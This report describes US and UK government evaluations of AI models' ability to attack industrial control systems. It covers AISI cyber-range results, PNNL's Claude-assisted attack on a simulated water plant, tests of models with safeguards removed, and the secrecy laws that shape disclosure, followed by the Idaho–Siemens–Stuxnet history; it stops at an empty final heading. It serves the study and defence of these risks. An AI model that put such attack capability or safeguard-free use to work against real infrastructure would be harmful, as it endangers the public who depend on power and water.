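# Government and classified testing of AI against critical infrastructure

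## What is tested, who tests it and what secrecy can mean

Government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom test whether AI models can attack, or help people attack, the control systems that run power grids, water works and factories. They run the tests on laboratory copies of these systems. The practice combines the work of US energy laboratories, which have broken into copies of industrial equipment since the 2000s, with that of state AI institutes, which have measured the abilities of new models since 2023. Some results are published with a score and a description of the method, some appear as a sentence in a press release, and some are not published. Since mid-2026 the main US assessment of AI cyber capability has been classified, while the United Kingdom still publishes scores.

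### A water plant and its controls

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in a September 2023 security guide. In chlorine dosing at a water treatment plant, for example, a sensor in the pipe measures the chlorine in the water and sends the reading to a controller. The controller, often a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC), compares the reading with a set point, the value the engineers want, and sends a correction to an actuator, here the dosing pump. The pump adds more or less chlorine, and the sensor measures again. Loops like this repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

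Operators monitor the process and can change set points on a screen called the human-machine interface. A distributed control system usually coordinates the controllers on a single site. A utility that also has pumping stations and reservoirs spread across a county needs supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which collects readings from remote sites and sends them commands from one control centre. The term "industrial control system" covers all of these.

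The office network, which handles email, billing and maintenance planning, sits above the control room. Engineers commonly draw these networks as a stack called the Purdue Model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists its levels: sensors and actuators at level 0, controllers at 1, operator screens and SCADA at 2, site-wide systems such as databases of past readings at 3, and business networks at 4 and 5. An intruder who gets in through a phishing email starts near the top and has to work down.

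That descent used to be much harder. Early OT ran on specialised hardware with proprietary protocols, and owners kept it apart from other networks. According to NIST, they later connected it to corporate systems, added remote access and moved to standard computers and operating systems. An attacker can now make much of the descent with the skills used to attack ordinary office networks, so a general test of an AI model's hacking ability has some bearing on water plants even if it includes no water-plant equipment.

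It is only partly relevant, because the last stage is different. A program in a PLC acts directly on the physical world, so changing the chlorine set point changes the water. An attacker can also feed false readings to the operator's screen, to hide the change or trick staff into a harmful correction, or can interfere with the safety systems meant to catch dangerous conditions. Spare equipment protects against breakdowns, but NIST cautions that it may not be enough against a malicious attack (the same bad command will work on both pumps). Damage can also spread. In one of NIST's examples, a failure in a power company's microwave links leads to the loss of a large generating unit and then to a cascading blackout, which affects water treatment works that depend on the grid.

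To cause a particular effect, though, an attacker has to understand the process as well as the network: which set point matters, how far it can move before an alarm sounds, and what the safety system will do next. A test that ends when the model reaches the controller doesn't measure whether the model understands the process.

### Two questions under one name

"AI and infrastructure security" can refer to two nearly opposite problems. One is whether an AI model can break into a plant or help a person do so. The other is whether an attacker can fool, corrupt or extract private data from a model that the plant uses, such as one that predicts when a pump will fail.

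Official programmes often include both. CESER, the US Department of Energy (DOE) office for cybersecurity, energy security and emergency response, runs one called AI-FORTS. DOE's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* divides the programme into three parts. "Secure From AI" covers AI-enabled attacks and methods of evaluating them, "Secure With AI" covers tools for defenders, and "Secure AI" covers hardening the models that energy companies install.

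CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built two "AI testbeds" for energy infrastructure that a reader can easily confuse, though they test different things. DOE's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced Mjölnir in April. A utility uploads its own model to Mjölnir and attacks it to see whether it misbehaves or leaks data. Three months later, DOE's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) described Stormbreaker, which extends Mjölnir to large language models and to agents, programs in which a model takes actions through software tools. Operators can use Stormbreaker to find out how well AI supports defensive work or how an adversary might use it, so the model being tested can be the attacker.

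In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies issued joint guidance on installed AI. It covers risks such as models that lose accuracy as a plant changes, false alarms that distract operators, and prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a model will read. The agencies conclude that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in OT.

The two problems overlap. Sage Briscoe, who heads AI-FORTS, has pointed out that any new software may give attackers another entry point, as ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* reported in November 2026. But evidence about one problem doesn't carry over to the other. Showing that a pump-failure predictor resists tampering doesn't show whether a language model can get from the office network to the PLC. From here on, this report is mainly about the attacking model.

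### The bodies involved

The US energy laboratories have the target systems and the engineers for these tests. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) operates a model water treatment plant, Livermore built the two testbeds above, and Sandia is developing a project to evaluate AI in simulated energy infrastructure. CESER sponsors much of this work and connects it with utilities.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian government networks and advises infrastructure owners. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects military and other national security systems. In October 2026 it issued operational technology (OT) security guidance for the owners of those systems, as ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes.

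The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's testing centre within NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that remained unreleased. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and gave its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

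That counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what new models can do and publishes many of its findings. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ that turns such knowledge into advice for businesses and the public.

### From a model to a result

Testers first need access to a model, and the version they get matters more than one might expect. Developers can grant access before public release, known as pre-deployment access, but the window is often short. In his talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI gives this as one reason the institute bet early on automated tests (Ghanem, 2025). Between two rounds of testing, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which did markedly better than the earlier one although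 both had the same product name.

A released model may refuse to write an attack whether or not it could write one. Developers therefore often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST confirms. Tests on these models estimate what the model could do for someone who got past its protections, not what an ordinary customer could get from it.

Then the testers choose tools and a target. A language model alone only produces text, so they wrap it in a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and read the results. It is hard to determine how much the scaffold contributes to the outcome. In summer 2025 PNNL researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scaffold with ready-made attack tools and had it attack the simulated water treatment plant that the laboratory operates for CISA. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports PNNL's estimate that reconstructing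 an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. When one prepared tool for getting around a Windows security feature failed, the model switched to another known technique. Anthropic supplied the model, and PNNL supplied the plant and the expertise. The researchers were doing adversary emulation, which means re-creating a specific attacker or attack to improve defences. The estimate therefore shows how much time skilled people with prepared tools might save, and is very little evidence of what a beginner could do.

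The simplest test is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find a string of text hidden on a vulnerable server. Grading is easy because testers only have to check whether the string matches. Ghanem said that most such exercises run only on Linux servers, their networks are flat, and few include realistic monitoring. AISI moved to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete a chain of steps. It built them from virtual machines so that it could mix operating systems and put firewalls between machines. For OT, Ghanem said, a range might emulate controller hardware so that testers can check whether the model affected it.

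One attempt proves little, because language models don't give the same output every time. UK AISI ran ten attempts per model on its ranges, each with a limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A model that fails within the limit might succeed with more tokens. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a limit of 2.5 million tokens on short tasks, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do. The limit on a range was as high as 100 million tokens, and more would probably still have helped.

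Results also depend on how a test is scored. "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours by the institute's estimate. In UK AISI's first published results, Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished, so it scores zero on completions, even though it averaged 16 steps, half the total. The later checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, which no model had managed before. With only ten attempts, three successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. These ranges also had no active defenders, and the model started with a foothold inside the network. UK AISI says the results don't establish how models would fare against defended, real-world systems.

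Last, somebody decides who reads the result, which may go to the developer and a group of officials, or to the public. CAISI shares its work with an interagency group of national security experts. AISI also writes public posts. The two institutes have published together, including NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which charts how often that model and others turned a known software flaw into a working attack.

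### Four reasons why a result may be missing

A result may be classified, meaning that a government has restricted it on national security grounds to people with clearance and a need to know. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a benchmarking process that is classified from the start (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

Statutes can protect information that isn't classified. In the United States, they mainly protect details about the target, as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) or Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). The concern behind these protections predates AI, but AI adds to it. In its first assessment of AI risks to energy infrastructure, DOE committed to examining whether public data about the sector could harm the sector's security, including when combined with AI tools.

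Contracts are another barrier to disclosure. A developer that hands over an unreleased model will want terms on who may use it and what they may disclose. The June 2026 order provides for nondisclosure and intellectual-property conditions on government access. The parties can usually agree to lift contractual secrecy, which makes it in one respect the weakest of the legal barriers.

A result may also be unpublished even though no rule forbids its release, because nobody has written the report or someone has decided not to issue it. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Outsiders cannot tell whether a report is classified, confidential or unfinished, and people often call all three "classified".

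One test can involve all four kinds of secrecy. Suppose a laboratory tests an unreleased model by having it attack a copy of a real town's waterworks. The utility supplied its network drawings under a statute that keeps them from the public. The attack used a controller flaw that the manufacturer hasn't fixed, and an intelligence agency has classified the method. The developer's contract forbids the laboratory to name the model. The model succeeded in seven of ten attempts, but nobody has got round to releasing that score. The conclusion is public, because an agency has told utilities to take that type of controller off the internet. The advice may be sound, but outsiders can't check it, and releasing any one of the missing pieces wouldn't help them much.

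The PNNL test is a milder, real case. Anthropic named the model, the kind of plant and the estimated time saved, but did not give the number of runs or a success rate. Nothing in its account suggests that those figures are classified or legally protected.

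## The laws that protect information about infrastructure, 2002 to today

When a utility in the United States lends its drawings to a test laboratory, who else can see them depends mainly on two sets of rules, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) and Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). Both grew out of the attacks of September 2001. Congress created PCII to persuade companies to tell the government about their weaknesses. The federal energy regulator created CEII because its public files already contained a lot that an attacker could use. Neither Congress nor the regulator was thinking of AI models as attackers, so the rules fit some parts of a test much better than others.

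### PCII and reluctant owners

After the September 11 attacks, the federal government wanted to know where privately owned infrastructure was weak. Owners were reluctant to share this information because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone request documents that a federal agency holds, and they also worried about lawsuits and regulators. President George W. Bush's draft of the homeland security bill offered a FOIA exemption for information about vulnerabilities. A House committee widened the exemption to cover a new category, "critical infrastructure information", and added some of the other protections that industry wanted (Congressional Research Service, 2003). These provisions became the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002.

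eCFR's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2026) gives the current procedure. A company, a private person, a state or local government, or an industry group acting for its members can submit information. The submission must be voluntary, meaning the Department of Homeland Security hasn't used a legal power to demand it, and must go to the PCII office at CISA or an official that office has designated. The submitter marks the information with a statement that they expect protection, and certifies that it isn't customarily public. Protection begins on receipt, before anyone has checked the claim.

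The definition covers any past or planned assessment of how well a system would resist attack, explicitly including security testing. If a utility submitted a report on an AI model attacking the utility's own substation, both the report and the utility's identity would therefore qualify.

PCII status does not expire. Information loses it only if the submitter asks in writing or the office finds that the information was customarily public when submitted. A diagram from 2007 can remain PCII after the utility has scrapped the equipment.

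Federal employees can see PCII for security purposes, and state and local officials can too under an agreement with the programme. Contractors' staff have to sign nondisclosure agreements. Federal officials can also give it to Congress, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress) and the department's inspector general without the owner's consent. Regulators can't use it for other regulatory purposes unless the owner and the programme manager agree, and nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the owner's consent.

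Under the U.S. Code (2024), a federal officer or employee who knowingly releases PCII without authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from the job. On its face, this penalty doesn't apply to most staff at the national laboratories, because they work for contractors rather than the government, though nondisclosure agreements still bind them. The programme can also stop giving PCII to anyone who misuses it.

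The Act doesn't cover information that someone obtains independently. A journalist who lawfully gets the same diagram from another source can publish it. Submitting information as PCII also doesn't satisfy a duty to report the same facts under another law. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2009), the county had obtained PCII status for its digital base map and cited that status when it refused to release the map to an open-government group. A California appeals court held that the federal restrictions apply to governments that receive PCII from the department, but not to the body that submitted it.

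Congress gave the department 90 days to set up procedures. The final rule appeared in the Federal Register (2006), almost four years after the Act. The amendments in the Federal Register (2022) were largely technical, updating definitions and citations and correcting errors. As of July 2026 the programme still followed the 2006 model.

### CEII and documents already on file

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity transmission and gas pipelines and licenses hydroelectric dams. Companies have to send it detailed documents, many of which used to be public. In October 2001 FERC issued a policy on restricting access to such documents, and it adopted formal rules in 2003. In a 2016 proposal, it said it received more than 7,000 documents a year submitted as critical energy infrastructure information (CEII), the vast majority about hydroelectric projects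 (FERC, 2020).

At first CEII had weaker legal protection than PCII, because an agency can't create a FOIA exemption by writing a rule. FERC had to fit its documents into existing exemptions. Then in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps of a naval ammunition depot, the Supreme Court sharply narrowed one exemption that agencies had used for security details. Congress gave CEII its own exemption in 2015, the year after the press obtained a leaked FERC grid analysis. The exemption was part of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act, a highway law with some grid-security provisions. FERC amended its rules to reflect the change in an order published in the Federal Register (2016).

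The acronym now covers two overlapping definitions. Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) contains both:

- Critical *electric* infrastructure information relates to important parts of the bulk-power system, roughly the large power stations and high-voltage lines. FERC or the Secretary of Energy has to designate it.
- Critical *energy* infrastructure information is the older category and also takes in gas and other energy facilities. It means specific engineering, vulnerability or design details that could help somebody plan an attack. A facility's general location isn't enough.

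The electric definition excludes classified information, which has its own rules. DOE's version, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), also excludes equipment for the local distribution of electricity. For a test laboratory, this means that a high-voltage substation that feeds a region may qualify, but a small one that steps power down for a few streets may not.

Anyone who files a document with FERC can request CEII treatment by marking the sensitive parts, explaining why they qualify and supplying a public version where practicable. FERC keeps the marked parts non-public while the request is pending. Its CEII coordinator decides whether to grant the request and can also apply the designation to material that FERC staff produce.

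A designation lasts up to five years, and the coordinator can renew it. Even after the five years end, FERC keeps the document non-public until the coordinator removes the designation.

Outsiders have a much better chance of seeing CEII than PCII. A university researcher can ask FERC for it, explain why the work can't proceed without it and sign a nondisclosure agreement. FERC's CEII coordinator then weighs the need against the sensitivity of the information. If the coordinator refuses, the researcher can appeal to FERC's general counsel and then go to court. Landowners near a project can get detailed route maps without signing anything.

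FERC staff who knowingly and wilfully release CEII can lose their jobs, and FERC can refer them for possible prosecution. Commissioners may be referred to DOE's inspector general. Outside recipients are bound by agreements in which they acknowledge that they may face civil or criminal sanctions.

The biggest gap is that information can qualify as CEII only if a federal agency has it. FERC concluded in 2016 that it couldn't designate material that its staff look at but never take into custody. Indicated ISO/RTOs and Indicated Transmission Owners' *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026), a June filing by six grid operators and eight utilities, asked FERC to address this gap. Grid operators constantly exchange sensitive data with developers and consultants under agreements that vary by region. New York's operator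 alone had been handling 1,421 to 2,461 requests a year. If one operator guards its data closely, an attacker may be able to get much of the same data from a neighbouring operator.

The petitioners also argued that AI makes small disclosures more dangerous, since someone could use it to combine many harmless-looking pieces. They offered no test of this claim, and they have an interest in tighter control. But they warned that excessive restrictions could obstruct research and grid construction. When they filed, FERC hadn't updated its CEII rule since 2016.

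### Requests for the test results themselves

PCII and CEII both fall under FOIA's exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects. Other exemptions could also apply to an AI test. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, possibly including details about a developer's unreleased model. Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold some internal drafts and advice. Exemption 7(F) covers law-enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life, but a laboratory would have to show that its test report was a law-enforcement record.

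These laws differ in how much choice they leave agencies. An agency can usually release an internal draft, and since 2016 it has had to foresee some harm from release before refusing. But the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 forbids it to release Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII).

In the United Kingdom, the right to request information depends on which institution holds it. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 doesn't treat GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, as a public authority, so nobody has a right under the Act to request records from either. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has to answer requests.

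Section 23, though, lets AISI refuse to release anything that GCHQ supplied, directly or indirectly, or that relates to GCHQ. This exemption is absolute, so the department doesn't have to consider whether publication would serve the public interest. Section 24 covers other information where an exemption is "required for the purpose of safeguarding national security", but the department must weigh the public interest before using it. A minister can sign a certificate supporting either claim, and a tribunal can review the certificate. Departments sometimes cite both sections without saying which one applies, so that the refusal doesn't reveal whether an intelligence agency was involved.

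If AISI runs a test alone, it has to justify withholding the score. If the NCSC supplied the score, or the score relates to the NCSC's work, AISI may not have to weigh the public interest in releasing it. The exemptions allow AISI to refuse requests, but they don't prevent it from publishing voluntarily. The Official Secrets Act 1989 deals separately with criminal disclosure.

### A substation and five pieces of information

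Suppose a US national laboratory wants to test an AI model on a copy of a high-voltage substation belonging to Northfield Electric, an invented utility. Northfield sends its network diagram to CISA's PCII office, which validates it and shares it with the laboratory. Northfield also sends DOE its power-flow data, which models how much electricity each line carries and what happens when one fails. DOE designates this data as CEII. The AI model attacks the copy 20 times and opens the circuit breakers in 12 attempts. Assume nobody has classified the work and no contract, such as a CRADA, restricts the results.

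| Item | PCII | CEII | Can the laboratory publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network diagram | Yes | Possibly, if DOE also designates it | Not without Northfield's written consent |
| Power-flow data | No, because it went to DOE outside the PCII programme | Yes | No |
| Attack transcript | Where it reproduces the diagram | DOE could designate parts | Only with redactions |
| Success rate, 12 of 20 | No, if Northfield stays anonymous | Hard to justify | Yes |
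| "The model opened the breakers in most attempts" | No, on the same condition | Hard to justify | Yes |

Whether the diagram is PCII depends on how Northfield sent it. If Northfield had emailed it straight to a researcher at the laboratory, it would not be PCII, however sensitive it was. Similarly, if Northfield had given the power-flow data only to the contractor that runs the laboratory, a lawyer might have to decide whether DOE had received it. It would be sensible to settle that before the test. The data probably also describes neighbouring utilities' lines, so Northfield's consent might not be enough to publish it.

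The transcript is the hardest item to protect under these laws. It records every command the model ran and every reply, so it will contain device names and network addresses from the diagram, which the laboratory can replace. It may also contain a working method of attacking a type of relay that hundreds of utilities use. That method isn't information about Northfield, and Northfield never submitted it, so it doesn't qualify as PCII. DOE could try to designate it as CEII, because the electric definition includes information that an agency generates. But these laws were built around the details of a facility and are awkward to apply to a general technique, even though the technique might be more useful to an attacker than the address of any one device.

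The success rate is easier to release. An attacker couldn't learn from 12 out of 20 alone which substation to choose or what to type. The laboratory would have to leave out Northfield's name and any detail that identified it, because the submitter's identity is also PCII. The Act allows for something like the one-sentence conclusion, since the government can issue public warnings based on PCII if it conceals the source and any proprietary details. An agency might still choose to withhold an unfinished report under exemption 5, but the PCII rules wouldn't require it to.

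If AISI ran the same test in Britain, a utility would probably rely on section 41 (information given in confidence) or section 43 (commercial interests) to protect its drawings. AISI could publish the score. If it didn't and someone requested the score, the outcome might depend on whether the NCSC had taken part.

### Protection for the target or for its owner

Critics object that laws like these help companies and agencies hide embarrassing findings. Supporters usually reply that without protection, owners would share nothing and the government would know less.

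The critics' best evidence comes from the handling of fines against utilities. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforces security standards for the grid and files a notice with FERC when it penalises a company. Outsiders asked FERC to release the non-public parts of these notices. NRECA, the trade association for electric cooperatives, opposed the requests in *Filing FERC NERC Notices of Penalty*, citing the CEII rules and national security. In 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed publishing the violators' names, but in 2020 they reversed course and decided to treat the entire filings as CEII. There is a security case for this while a weakness remains open, since even a name might help someone choose a target, but the case is much weaker once the utility has fixed the problem. Withholding the names also prevents the public from learning which companies broke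 the rules, which benefits those companies whatever the motive.

PCII status can also protect a company in a lawsuit. The bar on direct use in civil cases extends to drafts and copies that the company keeps, even in pretrial discovery, according to the eCFR. But the protection doesn't cover information that someone obtains independently, and Santa Clara County couldn't use it to withhold its map. Congress and federal auditors can read PCII. Members of the public can't, and they have no equivalent of FERC's procedure for requesting CEII, so they have little chance of checking whether a PCII claim is sound.

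The evidence for the reply is weaker than its supporters suggest. GAO reviewed the PCII programme in April 2006 and reported that companies were still reluctant to submit information because they were unsure how the department would use it and who would see it. This supports the claim that owners care about confidentiality, but it also shows that a legal promise wasn't enough to persuade them. In the 2026 petition, Indicated ISO/RTOs and Indicated Transmission Owners observed that companies have an incentive to label information merely "confidential" when it should perhaps be CEII, since they get similar protection with less risk of sanctions.

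The reply seems right about drawings and power-flow data, which owners often don't have to give a test laboratory. It doesn't justify withholding an anonymous score, because Northfield loses very little if the public learns that a model succeeded 12 times out of 20 on an unnamed substation.

Industry makes the same argument for the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same acronym, CISA, as the agency. That law protects companies from liability when they share signs of an attack, technical weaknesses or defensive measures with the government and one another. It also exempts from FOIA what they share with the government. It could therefore cover the relay technique in Northfield's transcript if a company found it and passed it on.

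The law had a ten-year limit. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Business groups lobbying for renewal told House leaders in July that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a Treasury Department clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and fix software flaws. They gave no figures on how much sharing had fallen during the earlier lapses.

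Congress has since extended the law to 11 December 2026. The House version of the annual defence bill would keep it in force through 2035 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Banks and utilities were still pressing for the longer extension in early November (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Separate statutes with no expiry date govern PCII and CEII, so Northfield's diagram and power-flow data would keep their status even if the 2015 law lapsed again.

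## Idaho's tests of Siemens controllers and the Stuxnet question, 2003 to 2011

Companies that make control equipment don't want attackers to read about its flaws, so in the 2000s several of them let US government laboratories attack their products on condition that the results stayed private. In 2008 the German company Siemens arranged such a test at Idaho National Laboratory (INL). In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had attacked Siemens controllers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. In January 2011 the *New York Times* suggested that the Idaho work might have helped the people who created the worm. Public evidence still doesn't show whether it did.

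### The National SCADA Test Bed

Hank Kenchington of the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) told Automation World that a presidential commission in the late 1990s had drawn attention to the risk of cyber attacks on control systems, and that the Bush administration called securing them a national priority in 2003. DOE created the National SCADA Test Bed that year, and Idaho set it up with Sandia National Laboratories. DOE's *National SCADA Test Bed* also lists Argonne, Lawrence Berkeley, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest as members.

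The test bed was a network of sites. A DOE fact sheet, also titled *National SCADA Test Bed*, lists 17 facilities, with 61 miles of high-voltage line and seven substations. Sandia's part included a red team facility, where specialists act as attackers.

DOE's Office of Electricity Delivery and Energy Reliability funded and directed the programme. The department's *DOE National SCADA Test Bed Program Multi-Year Plan*, for fiscal years 2008 to 2013, justified public funding on the grounds that companies had little market incentive to invest in more secure control systems and the energy sector had no shared place to test them.

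The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had a separate, parallel programme at Idaho, the Control Systems Security Program. The two departments shared INL's test centre, but it was the DHS programme that tested the Siemens system.

### What vendors signed and what the public could read

Under the DOE programme, a vendor signed either a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) or a nondisclosure agreement with Battelle Energy Alliance, the contractor that managed Idaho National Laboratory (INL). The vendor provided hardware, software and technical support. INL planned and ran the test, then reported the results to the vendor. INL's *Common Cyber Security Vulnerabilities Observed in Control System Assessments* (2008) explains that these agreements protected the vendor from public disclosure of the findings. Some vendors advertised their participation, as Telvent did in *Telvent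 working with NSTB on SCADA security* (2007).

INL's testers asked the vendor how the system worked and often started on the control network itself, assuming that an attacker had already got through the outer defences. First they ran standard checks, such as scanning for open connections, cracking passwords and fuzzing (sending malformed data to see what breaks). Then they tried to achieve specific goals, such as changing alarms and commands. A laboratory assessment could take two or three months and up to 900 researcher-hours.

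After the vendor made fixes, INL tested the system again. Researchers then usually visited a utility that used the product and checked their findings on a backup copy, because attacking a live control system could have caused an outage. A visit took two or three weeks.

This cooperation gave INL a far more detailed understanding of each product than a blind attack would have in the same time. INL's staff also learned a great deal about how to attack each one.

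The public got summaries without vendors' names. The 2008 report draws on 16 assessments from 2003 to 2007 and groups the problems into categories such as weak authentication, unpatched software and failure to check incoming data. It includes only problems researchers found in more than one system. This helps conceal the vendors, but it also leaves out any flaw peculiar to one product, which could be exactly what an attacker targeting a particular plant would want to know. INL published another summary, *NSTB Assessments Summary Report*, in 2010.

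Even customers didn't always see the results. According to Idaho National Laboratory (INL), some vendors shared them openly, while others thought any disclosure could expose their customers to attack. Most of the systems became more secure after testing, though vendors hadn't dealt with every finding. A utility might therefore have been running a product with a known flaw that neither INL nor the vendor had told it about.

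### Siemens sends PCS 7 to Idaho

The main primary document on the Siemens test is *Control System Security Assessments* (2008), a set of slides by Marty Edwards of INL and Todd Stauffer of Siemens. Stauffer was the marketing manager for PCS 7, the system under test. PCS 7 is a complete control system, with operator screens, servers, controllers and an engineering station for programming the controllers.

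Siemens asked DHS to test its system partly to check the security design and to use INL's unusual skills. As an example of those skills, the slides cite Aurora, a 2007 experiment in which INL wrecked a generator with cyber commands. Siemens also wanted its security staff to learn attackers' methods and its customers to comply more easily with new federal rules on chemical plants. Another reason was that no recognised body yet certified such systems. Siemens said the government would benefit too, because DHS and INL would learn more about protecting control systems.

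The slides give this timetable:

- **March 2008:** Siemens and the testers meet to plan the work.
- **May and June:** Siemens ships a test system from Germany to Idaho Falls, and the team sets it up.
- **1 July to 15 September:** INL runs the tests.
- **15 November:** INL delivers its final report to Siemens.
- **15 May 2009:** Siemens's own follow-up report is due.

Edwards and Stauffer presented the slides to Siemens customers at a conference in Chicago in July 2008, so the later dates in them were planned. Neither organisation appears to have published the final report.

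The testers had seven targets. The first was to take over a server in the "demilitarised zone", a buffer network between the office and the control room. Others included getting into the engineering station and the operators' workstations, and breaking the encrypted link for remote users. The sixth, the most interesting in hindsight, was to alter the configuration of the controllers, including those in the safety system, without anyone noticing. Stauffer's part of the presentation ended with some early lessons, including that the engineering station "has the keys to the kingdom".

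Testing was due to start that month. The slides describe what INL intended to try and contain some general lessons. Anyone at the conference could have learned which parts of PCS 7 mattered most, but the slides don't explain how to exploit a particular flaw.

### What Stuxnet did to controllers and centrifuges

Stuxnet began to appear around the world in June 2009, mostly in Iran, though security researchers didn't understand what it was until the summer of 2010. It spread between Windows computers and could travel on a flash drive, so it could enter a plant with no direct internet connection. It did little harm on most computers.

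The German security researcher Ralph Langner ran the worm on Siemens controllers in his office and found that it acted only when it detected a particular arrangement of them. It then changed the program inside the controllers. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis of the code for the security company Symantec, describes how the worm also hid these changes from the people operating the equipment.

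The equipment was a set of gas centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Each is a tall cylinder with a rotor that spins uranium gas very fast to concentrate the rare form of uranium used in reactors and bombs. The altered program lay dormant for long periods, then changed the rotors' speed until they wobbled and broke. Meanwhile the worm played back readings it had recorded during normal operation, so operators saw nothing wrong, and the safety system that should have shut the plant down didn't react.

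The evidence of damage is good but indirect. One section of the code seems designed to command 984 linked machines, and international inspectors who visited Natanz in late 2009 found that Iran had taken exactly 984 centrifuges out of service. The Institute for Science and International Security, a private group in Washington, called Stuxnet the likely cause. Iran's president admitted only to "minor problems". The centrifuges were an old and unreliable design, so some would probably have failed anyway.

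### The suggestion in the *Times* and the replies

On 15 January 2011 the *Times* published Broad, Markoff and Sanger's *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay*. The reporters presented Stuxnet as a joint American and Israeli project, relying largely on experts and officials they didn't name. They wrote that the Siemens tests had given INL "the chance to identify well-hidden holes" that Stuxnet exploited the following year. They didn't claim to know that INL had found those holes or told anyone about them.

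Siemens replied that the tests were part of its routine efforts to protect its products from cyber attack. INL confirmed the partnership, said it had many others like it, and argued that the Chicago presentation hadn't detailed specific flaws an attacker could use. It also said it couldn't comment on its classified missions.

The slides support INL's account of the presentation. Broad and colleagues quoted the words "Goal is for attacker to gain control" from one slide, but the original continues "of a server inside the DMZ", the buffer network. The shortened version sounds like a plan to seize the machinery. The article also calls PCS 7 a controller, which makes the test look closer to the attack on Natanz than it was. But INL's reply mostly concerned a public slide deck rather than the private findings, which were the subject of the suspicion.

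Edwards gave a firmer answer later that year, by then directing the DHS response team for industrial control systems, based at the Idaho laboratory. In KPBS's *Stuxnet Raises 'Blowback' Risk In Cyberwar* (2011), he denied that INL had any role in creating Stuxnet and said the weaknesses it exploited had been relatively well known. He wouldn't discuss other US agencies. He had been close to the Siemens test, so he knew much more about it than the journalists did, but he also had an obvious interest in defending it. A former intelligence official told the same programme that a project like Stuxnet would probably be so secret that DHS staff wouldn't know about it, so Edwards could have been sincere but wrong.

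In June 2012, the *Wall Street Journal* published a stronger allegation. In *U.S. Team and Israel Developed Iran Worm*, Gorman (2012) reported that INL had partnered with the CIA's Information Operations Center. A former US official told her that INL researchers had probed the specific control system used at Natanz and "found out how you could make them destroy themselves". The CIA declined to comment, as did DHS on the laboratory's behalf.

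In Gorman's account, the CIA worked with INL on the attack directly, whereas in the *Times* account, the government may have used the results of a defensive test for offense. If Gorman's sources were right, INL could have studied the Iranian equipment in a separate classified project, and the test for Siemens might have contributed only some experience.

### What Idaho could have supplied

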